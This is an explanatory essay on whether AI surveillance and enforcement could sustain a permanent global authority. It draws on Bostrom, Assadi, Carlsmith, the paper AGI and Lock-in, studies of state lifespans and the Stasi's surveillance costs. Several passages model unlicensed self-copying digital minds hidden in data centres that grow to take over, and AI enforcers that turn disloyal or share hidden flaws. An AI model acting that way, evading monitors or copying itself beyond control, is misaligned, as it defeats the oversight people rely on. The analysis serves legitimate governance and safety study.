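# AI surveillance and enforcement as a basis for permanent global coordination

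## Competitive selection and the case for a lasting global authority

The idea of using artificial intelligence (AI) to maintain a permanent worldwide order comes from a small literature on the very long-term future, much of it written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Some writers argue that once minds can run as software and copy themselves, the minds that copy fastest will come to dominate through competition, and much of what people value will disappear because it takes resources to keep. On this view, only a single power without rivals could hold the process back, and it would have to do so permanently. No past authority has lasted nearly that long. AI might change that because it could watch for rule-breakers, stop them, and keep both the rules and the people who apply them from changing, which human authorities have done unevenly.

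### Two kinds of worker

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, so whoever controls the machine can copy, edit, pause or reset it. It might be an emulation, meaning a software model of a particular human brain, or an AI built from scratch. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be copied exactly, and as fast as the supply of hardware allows. Population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of a human lifetime.

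Suppose two kinds of digital worker do the same job equally well, and each copy earns 100 a day. One kind, the hobbyists, spends 10 of this on music, games and conversation, while the other spends nothing on leisure. Both pay rent for the computers they run on and use whatever remains to make more copies. (The figures are invented, and pay is held fixed for simplicity.) When the rent is 50, a hobbyist has 40 left over and its competitor has 50, so both kinds multiply, but the hobbyists do so somewhat more slowly. More copies need more hardware, which drives up the rent. At 90, the hobbyists break even. At 95, they run at a loss and must give up their leisure or shut down, while the others still have 5 a day for further copying. By the time the rent reaches 100 and growth stops, no hobbyists remain.

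The story shows competitive selection, in which actors or designs that gain resources or multiply faster displace the others, whether or not anyone wants that result. Nobody in the story dislikes music or attacks anyone who plays it.

The rent mechanism is close to one that Shulman (2010) describes for emulations in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. As long as hardware costs less to rent than a skilled emulation can earn, someone profits from running another copy, and copying continues until the falling wage meets the price of computing. At that point even a modest edge in productivity lets one lineage outbid the rest for the hardware they need to stay alive. Competition could eliminate more than leisure. Shulman imagines an employer who saves a worker's state at its sharpest moment of the day, runs a copy of that state for each short task, and deletes the copy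 afterwards. Workers who accept this might produce several times as much on the same hardware as workers who object to deletion, so a wish to go on living would be a competitive disadvantage.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) turns this worry into an argument about world order. He argues that evolution's record of producing consciousness, language and civilisation does not show that it will probably continue in a good direction. Observers would see progress in their past even if such progress were very rare, he argues, because the planets where it failed have no observers. He adds that the past would also be a poor guide if the conditions of competition changed.

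Bostrom sketches two ways for things to go wrong while the economy prospers. In one, the fittest workers are conscious but do nothing except repetitive, intense labour. In the other, uploads (his term for emulated people) outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, which do tasks such as arithmetic or language better, until a rich and intricate society contains no conscious beings. He calls minds that keep consciousness and a taste for worthwhile activities "eudaemonic". He first argues that eudaemonic traits may put minds at a disadvantage, and that where they do, minds without them gain ground.

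People today do not feel much of this pressure. Bostrom attributes this to economies having grown faster than populations for some time, which depends on most people not wanting as many children as possible and on children taking years to grow up. A population of uploads could double in days. He also considers whether art and humour might survive as costly signals, as the peacock's tail does, but finds several reasons for doubt. Minds that reproduce by copying need not attract mates. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly may be able to prove its quality with fewer resources than a display requires. Many costly displays, such as the ceremonial destruction of wealth, also have little value in themselves.

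The second step is that restraint by some individuals does not help, because the unrestrained grow from an initial minority. Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing, and both occur in the example. The hobbyists increase in number but shrink as a share of the population if rent is below 90, and they die out if it is above 90. He considers even the milder outcome a disaster, since the non-hobbyists would use up space, energy and matter that could have served better purposes.

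One response to competitive selection is to prevent unwanted variants from arising, but Bostrom gives prevention only a supporting role. He thinks error-correcting codes and repeated checks of each copy before it runs could nearly eliminate random copying errors. But new traits also come from learning, enhancement, and combining modules in new ways, and nobody can foresee all the results. Banning these would make society static, which he thinks is too great a sacrifice. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would gladly copy themselves without limit and give up leisure to do it.

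His other route is to change incentives by taxing traits that crowd out eudaemonic ones and subsidizing minds that keep the eudaemonic traits. In the example, a tax of 10 a day on the workers without leisure would leave both kinds of worker with 90 for rent, so neither would have an advantage over the other.

Bostrom gives three reasons why people who want hobbyists to exist may not be able to simply pay for them. The more productive side may become powerful enough to seize property or rewrite the law. Later generations of hobbyists may lose their tastes. The survival of hobbyists is also a public good, which each person would rather leave others to fund.

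The last step of the argument is that selection also acts on states. If one country imposes the tax and its neighbour does not, the neighbour's economy grows faster, and the neighbour can eventually outspend, outfight or outlast the country with the tax. This might happen quickly. Shulman, who makes the same point about national rules on emulations, considers economies that double in weeks, in which a single permissive country could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Bostrom adds that governments that foresee this may drop their protective policies before anyone overtakes them. Only a power with no outside competitors can maintain such policies indefinitely, so he concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution.

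In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term is much broader than "world government". A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. All of these could solve global coordination problems. Below, "the authority" means the coordinating power, whether it is a state, a treaty body, an AI system or an alliance.

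Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. He also writes that one might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He discusses this possibility in only a sentence or two and doesn't estimate how likely it is. But his 2004 argument depends on something close to perpetual stability, because an authority that held competition back for a while and then broke up would only postpone the outcome.

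### Doubts about the starting point

Bostrom says he does not know whether the bad outcome is the default, and others think it may well not be. Beren Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), observes that plankton have lived for ages at the edge of subsistence in a nearly uniform ocean, yet they are enormously varied, with no single dominant type. When one type becomes common, others do well by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Millidge also argues that harsh competition produced kindness, loyalty and indignation at cheats, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. If so, competition among AIs could produce similar values.

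This is a serious reply to the claim that competition reduces everything to one design, but it offers less reassurance that particular values would survive. A world could be as varied as plankton and still contain nothing people care about. Millidge lists conditions that cooperative values need to evolve: roughly equal power, repeated dealings, reputations, and too little computing power for agents to work out in every case whether cheating would benefit them. He grants that advanced AIs might not meet several of these conditions. So the case for an authority depends on a danger that has been neither established nor ruled out.

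In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (July 2025), Joe Carlsmith raises a different doubt, about the remedy, by separating two problems that writers on the subject often treat as one. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement they could all trust would leave everyone better off. But some agents, which Carlsmith somewhat regretfully calls "locusts", may want only to grow and consume, and so have no reason to sign.

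The two workers can illustrate either problem. If the second kind would enjoy music and has given it up only to keep pace, both kinds would welcome a rule that protects leisure. If the second kind has no wish for leisure, the rule only harms it, and it will break the rule whenever it can get away with doing so. An authority mostly has to establish trust in the first case, but in the second it has to detect and stop unwilling parties for as long as any exist or could come into existence. That second task is much harder, which is why surveillance and enforcement matter so much to the argument.

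### Assadi's three conditions

Bostrom arrives at the singleton by ruling out alternatives. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* covers the same issues more neutrally and leaves more alternatives open. It defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition among actors causes the world to develop in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, though the result need not be bad.

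His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given area than foraging did, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights with foragers over land. Foragers moved away, died, or took up farming. After some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although the early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the foragers they displaced. No one chose this outcome, or could have, because coordination across continents was impossible. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he concedes that no memoirs from the period confirm that people disliked the change, and calls the account a plausible big picture. He also says the test is whether anyone chose the direction beforehand. Approval afterwards matters little, because competition also shapes preferences, and the minds it produces will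 probably find their world reasonable.

Assadi accepts that modern societies survive despite many practices that look like competitive handicaps. One reason he gives is that technology changes so quickly that different institutions become advantageous before the best-adapted ones have had time to spread. If technology eventually levels off, selection will have enough time to spread them. His two main scenarios for the future are digital minds and a race to settle space.

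He then names three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

The first is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. It would make choice possible but would not guarantee it.

Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same result without a ruler. Assadi cites an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another, and no outside power enforced the scheme. Such arrangements are harder between states, because each state has private information and cannot easily commit itself to future conduct.

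Alternatively, defending territory might be so much easier than taking it that a community can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because for a long time farmers could not reach them by sea.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, their absence sets a floor under its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

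Someone who put each factor at 70 percent would get a floor of about 34 percent, before any allowance for human extinction or a seizure of power by AI. Assadi argues that only someone very confident about at least one of the three factors can dismiss the possibility, though he does not argue for particular numbers. Millidge's argument bears on the assumption behind the formula, since unmanaged competition might produce an outcome that people would have chosen anyway.

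A singleton in Bostrom's broad sense includes the first condition and the stronger forms of the second, because a stable alliance of leading powers counts as a singleton. The defensive advantage is an alternative to a singleton. If that condition holds, much of the case for an authority no longer applies, although a community that can defend itself would still have no say over resources that nobody yet owns.

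Assadi also raises a difficulty that Bostrom passes over quickly. A world government that lasted a million years before splitting into competing states would be an astonishing success by any historical standard, but it would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the earth can support life, leaving most of the future to competition.

### The case in six premises

The case for a lasting authority built on AI therefore needs much more than a strong government with good software. It needs an authority that can deal with every serious defector, meaning any person, group or digital mind that breaks the common rules to gain a competitive advantage. The authority acts through enforcers, the people or AI systems that detect and stop defectors on its behalf. The case rests on six premises:

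1. AI can detect every defection that matters.
2. The authority can stop what it detects.
3. Rival powers could agree to set up such an authority, or one power could impose it.
4. The authority can keep its rules unchanged.
5. The enforcers stay loyal.
6. These margins hold as capabilities grow, over very long times and distances.

The first premise is demanding because defection could take place inside a single privately owned data centre, which might house an unlicensed population of fast-copying minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that society would therefore have to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, including private machines. The word "matters" allows for petty offences that never threaten the order as a whole, but how much it allows depends on how quickly a small breach can grow,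 and with copyable minds that could be very quickly.

The case fails if any of its six premises is false. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six are true would be about 26 percent. They are probably not independent. A reliable way to read a digital mind's intentions would help both to find defectors and to screen enforcers, so an undetected flaw in that method would weaken both premises.

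Much of the hope for the fifth premise rests on the ease of copying, which also causes the trouble. Shulman suggests that an authority could test one mind's loyalty exhaustively, staff a whole police force with copies of it, and replace each copy from the saved original before its values had time to shift. He infers that emulations would make a singleton easier to form. The economist Robin Hanson disputes this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He notes that in both organisms and human organisations, parts share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones, because parts that adapt to different circumstances diverge and correcting them takes a lot of resources. Fresh copies from one saved state would agree with each other but lack whatever their predecessors had learned on the job. Hanson thinks copying might make loyal organisations somewhat larger than today's, but he sees no particular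 reason for them to reach the size of a civilisation.

All six premises concern whether such an authority is feasible, not whether it is desirable. The writers most worried about competition are uneasy about creating one. Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad, with no better-run neighbour to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. Assadi thinks that moves towards world government would raise the risk of a global tyranny more stable than any before it. Carlsmith, who also separates feasibility from desirability, ends up thinking that the best futures would need competition to be constrained a good deal, but calls the means of doing so scary.

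## What permanence requires, and why past authorities ended

The most detailed argument that an institution could last for millions of years is Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). The paper assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It examines what an institution with access to AGI could preserve, and for how long.

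### Stability and lock-in

The paper calls an institution very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This is the probability that an exceptionally well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. Saying that a design is 50 percent likely to be very stable therefore expresses our ignorance about whether the design is a good one. If it is, the institution will almost certainly last.

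Lock-in is the point after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. Under this definition, there is notable uncertainty before that point about how the feature will turn out, and afterwards far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial chance. Human extinction is one example. If independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions, making global coordination permanently infeasible, the absence of a global authority would also be locked in.

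The philosopher Toby Ord earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires saying who is able to make the change, which is hard to settle when some of the minds concerned were built not to want it. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes today's values for ever from a thoughtful one that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

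An institution can also be stable against some causes of change and open to others. A world authority might permanently enforce a limit on copying minds and still let voters set its tax rates. Only the authority's existence and its basic limits on competition would need to be permanent.

The authors divide the problem into preserving a precise record of the institution's goals, continuing to act on those goals, and surviving disasters and enemies. They consider their arguments about records and survival solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep acting on the original goals, because although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could last that long if it were willing to give up growth and new technology. For a trillion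 years, leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a stable society is possible, and they regard a probability of at least 20 percent as fairly robust.

These are judgements about what is feasible, and the authors do not forecast that anyone will build such an institution. They assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and have given it the means to defend itself. Their confidence therefore depends on the third of the six premises, about how an authority could come to exist.

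### The yearly risk of failure

Let h be the chance per year that the authority breaks down irreversibly. If h stays constant, the probability of surviving for T years is exp(−hT), and the expected life is 1/h years. The odds of surviving are even when hT is about 0.69. For better than even odds, h must be below about 7 in 10 million over a million years, and below about 7 in 10 trillion over a trillion years.

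The million-year figure is stricter than it may look. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. That is about 1 in a million per year, which is slightly too high to meet the figure even if no one ever attacked the authority. The paper predicts that an AI civilisation would survive such disasters better than humans would, because it could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy while dust from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano blocked the sun.

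For deliberate threats, it helps to split the risk into three factors:

h = a × m × u

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year to break the authority, m is the chance that it misses an attempt, and u is the chance that it cannot undo an attempt it has missed. An enforcer turning against the authority also counts as an attempt. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 attempts a year, the authority misses 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 1,000 of the missed attempts cannot be undone. Then one attempt a year gets through on average, and h is 0.001. The authority would last 1,000 years on average, which is far too short for permanent coordination, though far longer than most states have lasted. For an even chance of lasting a million years, h would have to be about 1,400 times smaller. The authority might achieve this by missing only one attempt in a million and failing to undo only about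 1 in 14,000 of those.

The formula treats attempts as independent, but one flaw in the monitoring system could let through everyone who learned of it. So m might be tiny for centuries and then suddenly become large, and an average taken over those early centuries would leave out most of the danger.

The yearly risk h is also probably not constant. Suppose it starts at 0.001 and falls smoothly, tenfold each century. The yearly risks then add up to about 0.043, so the chance of ever failing is about 4 percent. Nine tenths of that risk falls in the first hundred years. If h instead halved each century, the chance of ever failing would be about 13 percent.

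If h fell quickly to 1 in 100,000 a year and stayed there, the authority could expect to last only about 100,000 more years. Even if h keeps falling, it may fall too slowly. Suppose it starts at 0.001 and is half as large after 100 years, a third as large after 200, a quarter as large after 300, and so on. The authority then has about a 40 percent chance of lasting a million years and a 10 percent chance of lasting a trillion, and its chances keep shrinking towards zero. Permanence therefore depends less on how low the risk is at the start than on whether it keeps falling fast enough.

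*AGI and Lock-in* gives some reasons to expect a fall. A dominant institution need not be perfectly stable when it begins. It could invest enough to last a few decades, use those decades to make itself safe for a few centuries, and continue in this way as it learned to build more reliable AI. Some of the main investments, such as central enforcement of international agreements, would come early, and further improvements might then take few resources. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that each further improvement might instead take more resources than the last. Defectors would also be learning during those centuries, so a better understanding of AI would not automatically favour the authority.

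AI could also raise h by speeding up events. According to the paper, if faster thinking accelerated politics and technology in proportion, people could see a great deal of turmoil in a single year. The paper gives this as a reason human leaders might want much more stable institutions just to keep power for their own lifetimes. But the speedup also makes the starting point worse. A state that would have lasted 300 years at the old pace would last about three calendar years if everything happened a hundred times faster.

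Uncertainty about h makes very long survival more likely than the average value of h would imply. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an authority's design brings h practically to zero, and an 80 percent chance that h is stuck at 0.001. The authority then has about a 20 percent chance of surviving a million years, but it would have practically no chance if h were known to be about 0.0008, the average of the two. If it survived its first 5,000 years, an observer could be about 97 percent sure that its design was the nearly riskless one. Figures like the 20 percent in *AGI and Lock-in* are best read as the chance that a nearly riskless design exists.

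### How small a breach can grow

The chance that a missed breach is irreversible depends on how fast the breach grows. Suppose a lineage of unlicensed digital minds starts with one part in a billion of the world's computing power, and the ratio of its share to everyone else's keeps doubling. Thirty doublings multiply that ratio by about a billion, which gives the lineage about half of the total. At one doubling a month, this takes two and a half years. With a growth advantage of only 1 percent a year, each doubling takes about 70 years, and 30 doublings take a little over 2,000 years.

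An authority can tolerate almost any breach of fixed size, but not one that compounds, even if it starts very small. A lineage that begins at one part in a trillion needs only about ten more doublings to become a majority than one that begins at one part in a billion. For a lineage that starts at one part in a billion to remain a minority for a million years, its growth advantage would have to be below about 0.002 percent a year.

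The arithmetic leaves out some obstacles. A lineage hidden in one data centre can double only until it fills the machines. After that it has to buy, steal or build more, which makes it easier to notice. Early discovery also makes a takeover much easier to stop. After a year of monthly doublings, the lineage still has only about four parts in a million, and after 20 months about a thousandth. So an authority that reliably inspected every machine once a year could miss the start of a fast takeover and still end it without much trouble.

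Slow growth gives the authority far more time to respond but may be harder to recognise as a threat. A firm whose workers take slightly less leisure than the rules require would look much like any other successful firm, and the authority would have to care about an advantage of 1 percent a year that would not become significant in the lifetime of anyone then alive.

### How long states have lasted

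Nobody has data on world authorities, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary states. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied them using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. If age made no difference, a state in its hundredth year would be as likely to end as one in its first, and states' lifespans would follow an exponential distribution.

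The researchers found instead that a state's risk of ending rose over about the first two centuries and then stayed high. Luke Kemp, one of the team, gives the details in a BBC article, reprinted by the Bangladesh Post as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The pattern appeared both in the team's own list of 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and in 291 states from the historical database Seshat. The rise remained when the team left out dynasties, which often end in family disputes over succession. To allow for disputed dates, the researchers used both early and late estimates for when each state began and ended.

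The risk of collapse levels off as states age, so a few have lasted for millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A person's risk of dying, by comparison, doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. The paper itself concludes, in a passage quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), that new states seem to have some benefit of youth, which fades. By that wording, states could become more vulnerable as much from losing an early advantage as from accumulating damage.

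Other studies have found no effect of age on an empire's risk of ending. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) studied 168 empires with an average lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. An exponential curve fits their lifespans well, which implies a constant yearly risk of about 1 in 300. At that rate, about six of the 168 should have lasted more than a thousand years, and five did. A statistical test found no significant departure from the curve, though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the curve is right. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of about 40 ancient empires also found a constant risk.

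Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers count. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) omits 30 entities because their dates or their status as states were too doubtful. These include Elam, in what is now Iran, and Venice, both of which Ciliberti places among the five longest-lived empires. Leaving out long-lived cases would tend to make old states look more fragile. There is also no single standard for an ending. Kemp's dataset can count a complete social collapse, a coup, or Rome's change from republic to empire as an ending.

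For this reason the historical figure is only a rough guide to h. A world authority could change hands and still restrain competition, in which case an "ending" of the historical kind would do no lasting harm. It could also keep its name and buildings while its rules changed completely, a failure that would not show up in the dates. Taken at face value, though, a yearly risk of 1 in 300 is nearly 5,000 times too high for even odds of surviving a million years.

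A bigger problem for the case is that neither study found that a state's risk of ending falls with age, so history seems to contain no group of states that had found a way to last permanently. If some states had been more durable than others, the fragile ones would have ended first, and the average risk among the survivors should have fallen. A constant or rising average suggests either that states differed little in durability, or that each state weakened with time and this cancelled out the effect.

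But nearly all of these states had neighbours. Ciliberti suggests that this is why empires did not become safer as they aged, since each had to keep adapting to rivals that were adapting too. If so, a world authority with no outside rivals might escape the pattern. But Scheffer and colleagues suggest causes that include growing inequality and environmental damage, which an authority could suffer even without rivals.

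### Foreign powers and the problem of succession

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four past causes of instability: foreign intervention, ageing and succession, new technology that favours new values, and internal rebellion. The paper does not claim that the list is complete, but argues that past instability is weak evidence about the future because AI or a more unified world could remove each cause.

Foreign intervention is the easiest cause to understand. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

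A world authority would face no foreign powers, except possibly aliens, but AI contributes little to this advantage. AI might help establish the authority by helping rival powers commit to it. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a world government is feasible if a large enough part of the world wants one. They add that such a government has not been technologically possible for long, so its absence from history is weak evidence against its feasibility. This protection from outside threats would last only while the authority stayed whole, since any region that successfully broke away would become a foreign power.

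In a post for Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan connects foreign influence with the second cause, succession. He observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or whether these ended by an accident that future rulers could learn to avoid.

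Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can last only if each generation of leaders chooses successors who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime must either let its future leaders learn from them, which weakens those leaders' belief, or fall dangerously far behind. He concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and that the main political danger is movement towards world government. The kind of authority considered here would combine the two. Caplan's analysis is a warning, but it also supports the claim that such an authority could last much longer than earlier regimes.

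In a later exchange, Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan adds that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so a revolutionary regime has bleak prospects until its founders die. He thinks China was very lucky to get a pragmatist like Deng. If luck mattered that much, a regime could keep its aims through several successions, but three cases are too few to show how often this would happen.

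AI is supposed to keep ageing from ending a ruler's power. It could help medicine stop human rulers from ageing, or AI systems could rule instead and never need to die. Keeping copies of these systems in many places would also protect them from accidents and assassins. This would matter only if ageing was an important reason why past rulers lost power, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Caplan thinks Stalin would have had an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia if his efforts to extend his life had succeeded, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed. He built a statistical model of how dictators lose power, and *AGI and Lock-in* cites his estimate that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in office only about four years longer than the usual term of around twelve years. Sandberg thinks the difference is small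 because the powerful people around dictators usually remove them before they reach old age.

The estimate is good evidence that immortality alone would not make most dictatorships permanent. It is weaker evidence about the rare ruler who has already eliminated every rival, and a permanent world authority would need only one such ruler. An average gain of four years would also result if 2 percent of dictators ruled for an extra 200 years and the rest gained nothing.

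Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. This may be because medicine has improved, or because dictators have become better at avoiding removal. The second explanation would be more worrying, because it would mean that the check Sandberg's model relies on is weakening.

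Replacing a succession of human rulers with a single long-lived AI solves Caplan's problem only if the AI's aims stay fixed while it learns about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about this part of the argument.

### New technology and internal rebellion

Technology can change which values succeed. Farming displaced foragers and also brought people together in larger groups. This favoured hierarchy, and people who had valued equality probably came to accept ranks and rulers. New ways of communicating have also spread new beliefs, as the printing press helped spread Protestantism.

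*AGI and Lock-in* gives two reasons why this might stop. People may eventually invent all the major technologies, leaving no new ones to upset the balance of power. Before then, one coalition might become so dominant that differences in values no longer decide who wins. If its AI systems were as good at research, production and war as anyone else's, whatever goals they served, a small faction with more competitive values would have no advantage large enough to overcome the coalition's lead.

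The second reason depends heavily on the coalition's ability to detect rivals. A rival that doubles its relative share every month would close a billionfold lead in 30 months if no one interfered. A dominant authority could stop such a rival, but only if it found the rival in time. The assumption that values don't affect performance is also open to doubt, since minds without the hobbyists' tastes can do the same work at lower cost. An authority could ban those minds, but it would again have to detect them. If its own systems were reliable but not the most capable, it might even have to ban all more capable AI.

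Internal rebellion can succeed in two ways. The army or the security services may launch a coup or stand aside while others rebel, or rebels may win even though the state's supporters fight them. The proposed remedies are to replace disloyal supporters with AI systems that share the institution's goals, and to hold an overwhelming advantage in force over everyone else. If Sandberg is right that insiders bring down most dictators, replacing the insiders would do far more to preserve a regime than keeping its ruler young.

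This remedy assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of building AI systems that have the intended goals. The authors accept that humanity currently knows less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans. They argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It could manage with AI of roughly human ability and spend heavily on studying each system, because it would have no competitors who skipped the checks. Its AI also would not need to copy its founders' values exactly. For example, a system built to stop weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline cases and still prevent every serious one.

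An authority would have these advantages only after it had become dominant. While rival powers are still competing to build the most capable AI, a side that takes the time and money to check its systems carefully falls behind. The winner of such a race might therefore begin its rule with systems it did not fully understand, and its yearly risk might be highest at the start.

The protections against succession, new technology and coups all depend on AI systems continuing to pursue the authority's goals. A hidden flaw shared by those systems could therefore remove all three protections at once.

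## AI surveillance: what it could see and what it would cost

The first of the six premises is that AI can detect every defection that matters. Surveillance has three steps: collecting data on what people and machines are doing, working out what the data mean, and acting on the result. Cameras, phones and computers made collection cheap decades ago, but until recently only people could tell whether a conversation or a video was worth worrying about. Employing people to do this is expensive, which limited how much a state could watch.

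### The old limit on surveillance

The East German secret police, the Stasi, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. In 1989 it had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people, according to *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012). That is one employee for every 180 people, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives somewhat lower figures for the 1980s, with about 85,000 employees and 142,000 informers.

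Few of these people could judge what the information meant. The historian Gary Bruce, in a chapter of Spiekermann's *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014), describes the district of Perleberg, where 18 operational officers covered some 90,000 people. That left each officer with about 5,000 residents and more than 30 informers. The officers had to recruit and train every informer themselves, and this took so long that they often preferred to wait for tips from school principals, landlords and factory managers. By the regime's last years, such tips and the opening of mail led to at least 40 percent of the district's monitoring operations.

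Even the Stasi came nowhere near watching everyone constantly. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 of them, so watching one person around the clock takes nearly five employees. Watching everyone this way would take several times as many employees as the state had people.

Jedlitschka argues that the Stasi's system for storing and distributing information worked extremely well to the end and was not overwhelmed by its files. In his view, the regime fell because its elderly leaders did not respond to the reports they received. The Stasi could still have lacked people to interpret information, since its files contained only what officers and informers had found time to notice. But his argument also suggests that better surveillance would not have saved East Germany, and that an authority could detect every threat and still fail because nobody acted.

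AI removes much of the limit on how much surveillance data can be interpreted. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley (2025) imagines officers on every block recording what each passer-by wears and carries, and who is with them, in a searchable database. Nobody would pay officers to do this, as Stanley points out, but software can do it cheaply. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues that computers and networks made mass surveillance possible, and that AI now makes mass spying possible because it can understand recorded material. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) writes that people can already ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers.

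### The High-tech Panopticon

The best-known sketch of such a global system is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It addresses the risk that someone will invent a cheap and easy means of mass destruction, rather than competition among minds. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Punishment would not deter the few people willing to use one whatever happened to them, so the police would have to stop every one of them beforehand.

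In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck (the Orwellian name is deliberate). The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI classifies the wearer's movements and surroundings in real time. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a human "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. Bostrom also mentions a partial version, in which only people on a long list of possible suspects wear tags.

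He writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. In 2019 the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. World GDP that year was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates and $135 trillion after adjusting for purchasing power, which accounts for lower prices in poorer countries. The system would therefore have taken about 1.2 percent of GDP by the first measure and 0.8 percent by the second, so the claim holds only with the adjustment. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which sell at similar prices everywhere, while the adjusted figure is better for the wages of local officers. The world economy has since grown, and $140 per person now comes to about 1 percent of GDP even at market rates.

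So Bostrom's sum is about right, but he assumes the $140 price without deriving it. It allows only 1.6 cents for each hour of watching. He thinks the system might save money overall at this price, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce the need for police, courts and prisons. He also suggests the system might encourage practices that a lack of trust now discourages.

In East Germany, by contrast, surveillance seems to have reduced trust. Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of district borders. Each Stasi district office set its own strategy, so the intensity of spying changed at these borders, while the central government decided almost everything else. In counties with about 1.4 more informers per thousand people (one standard deviation), residents trusted strangers less after reunification, spent more time unemployed and earned €84 a month less. That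 is about €1,000 a year, several times the price of Bostrom's tag. Cameras might do less damage, since the harm may have come from being informed on by friends and colleagues. But a budget that counts only equipment and staff could leave out the largest cost, which is lost income among the people being watched.

### One AI for every person

*AGI and Lock-in* considers a stronger form of surveillance, in which a loyal AI of roughly human ability watches each person all the time. Such an AI should notice at least as much as a loyal human observer would, including things that simple software would miss. The paper bases its cost estimate on eight A100 AI chips, which together could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. Renting them cost about $10 an hour in 2022.

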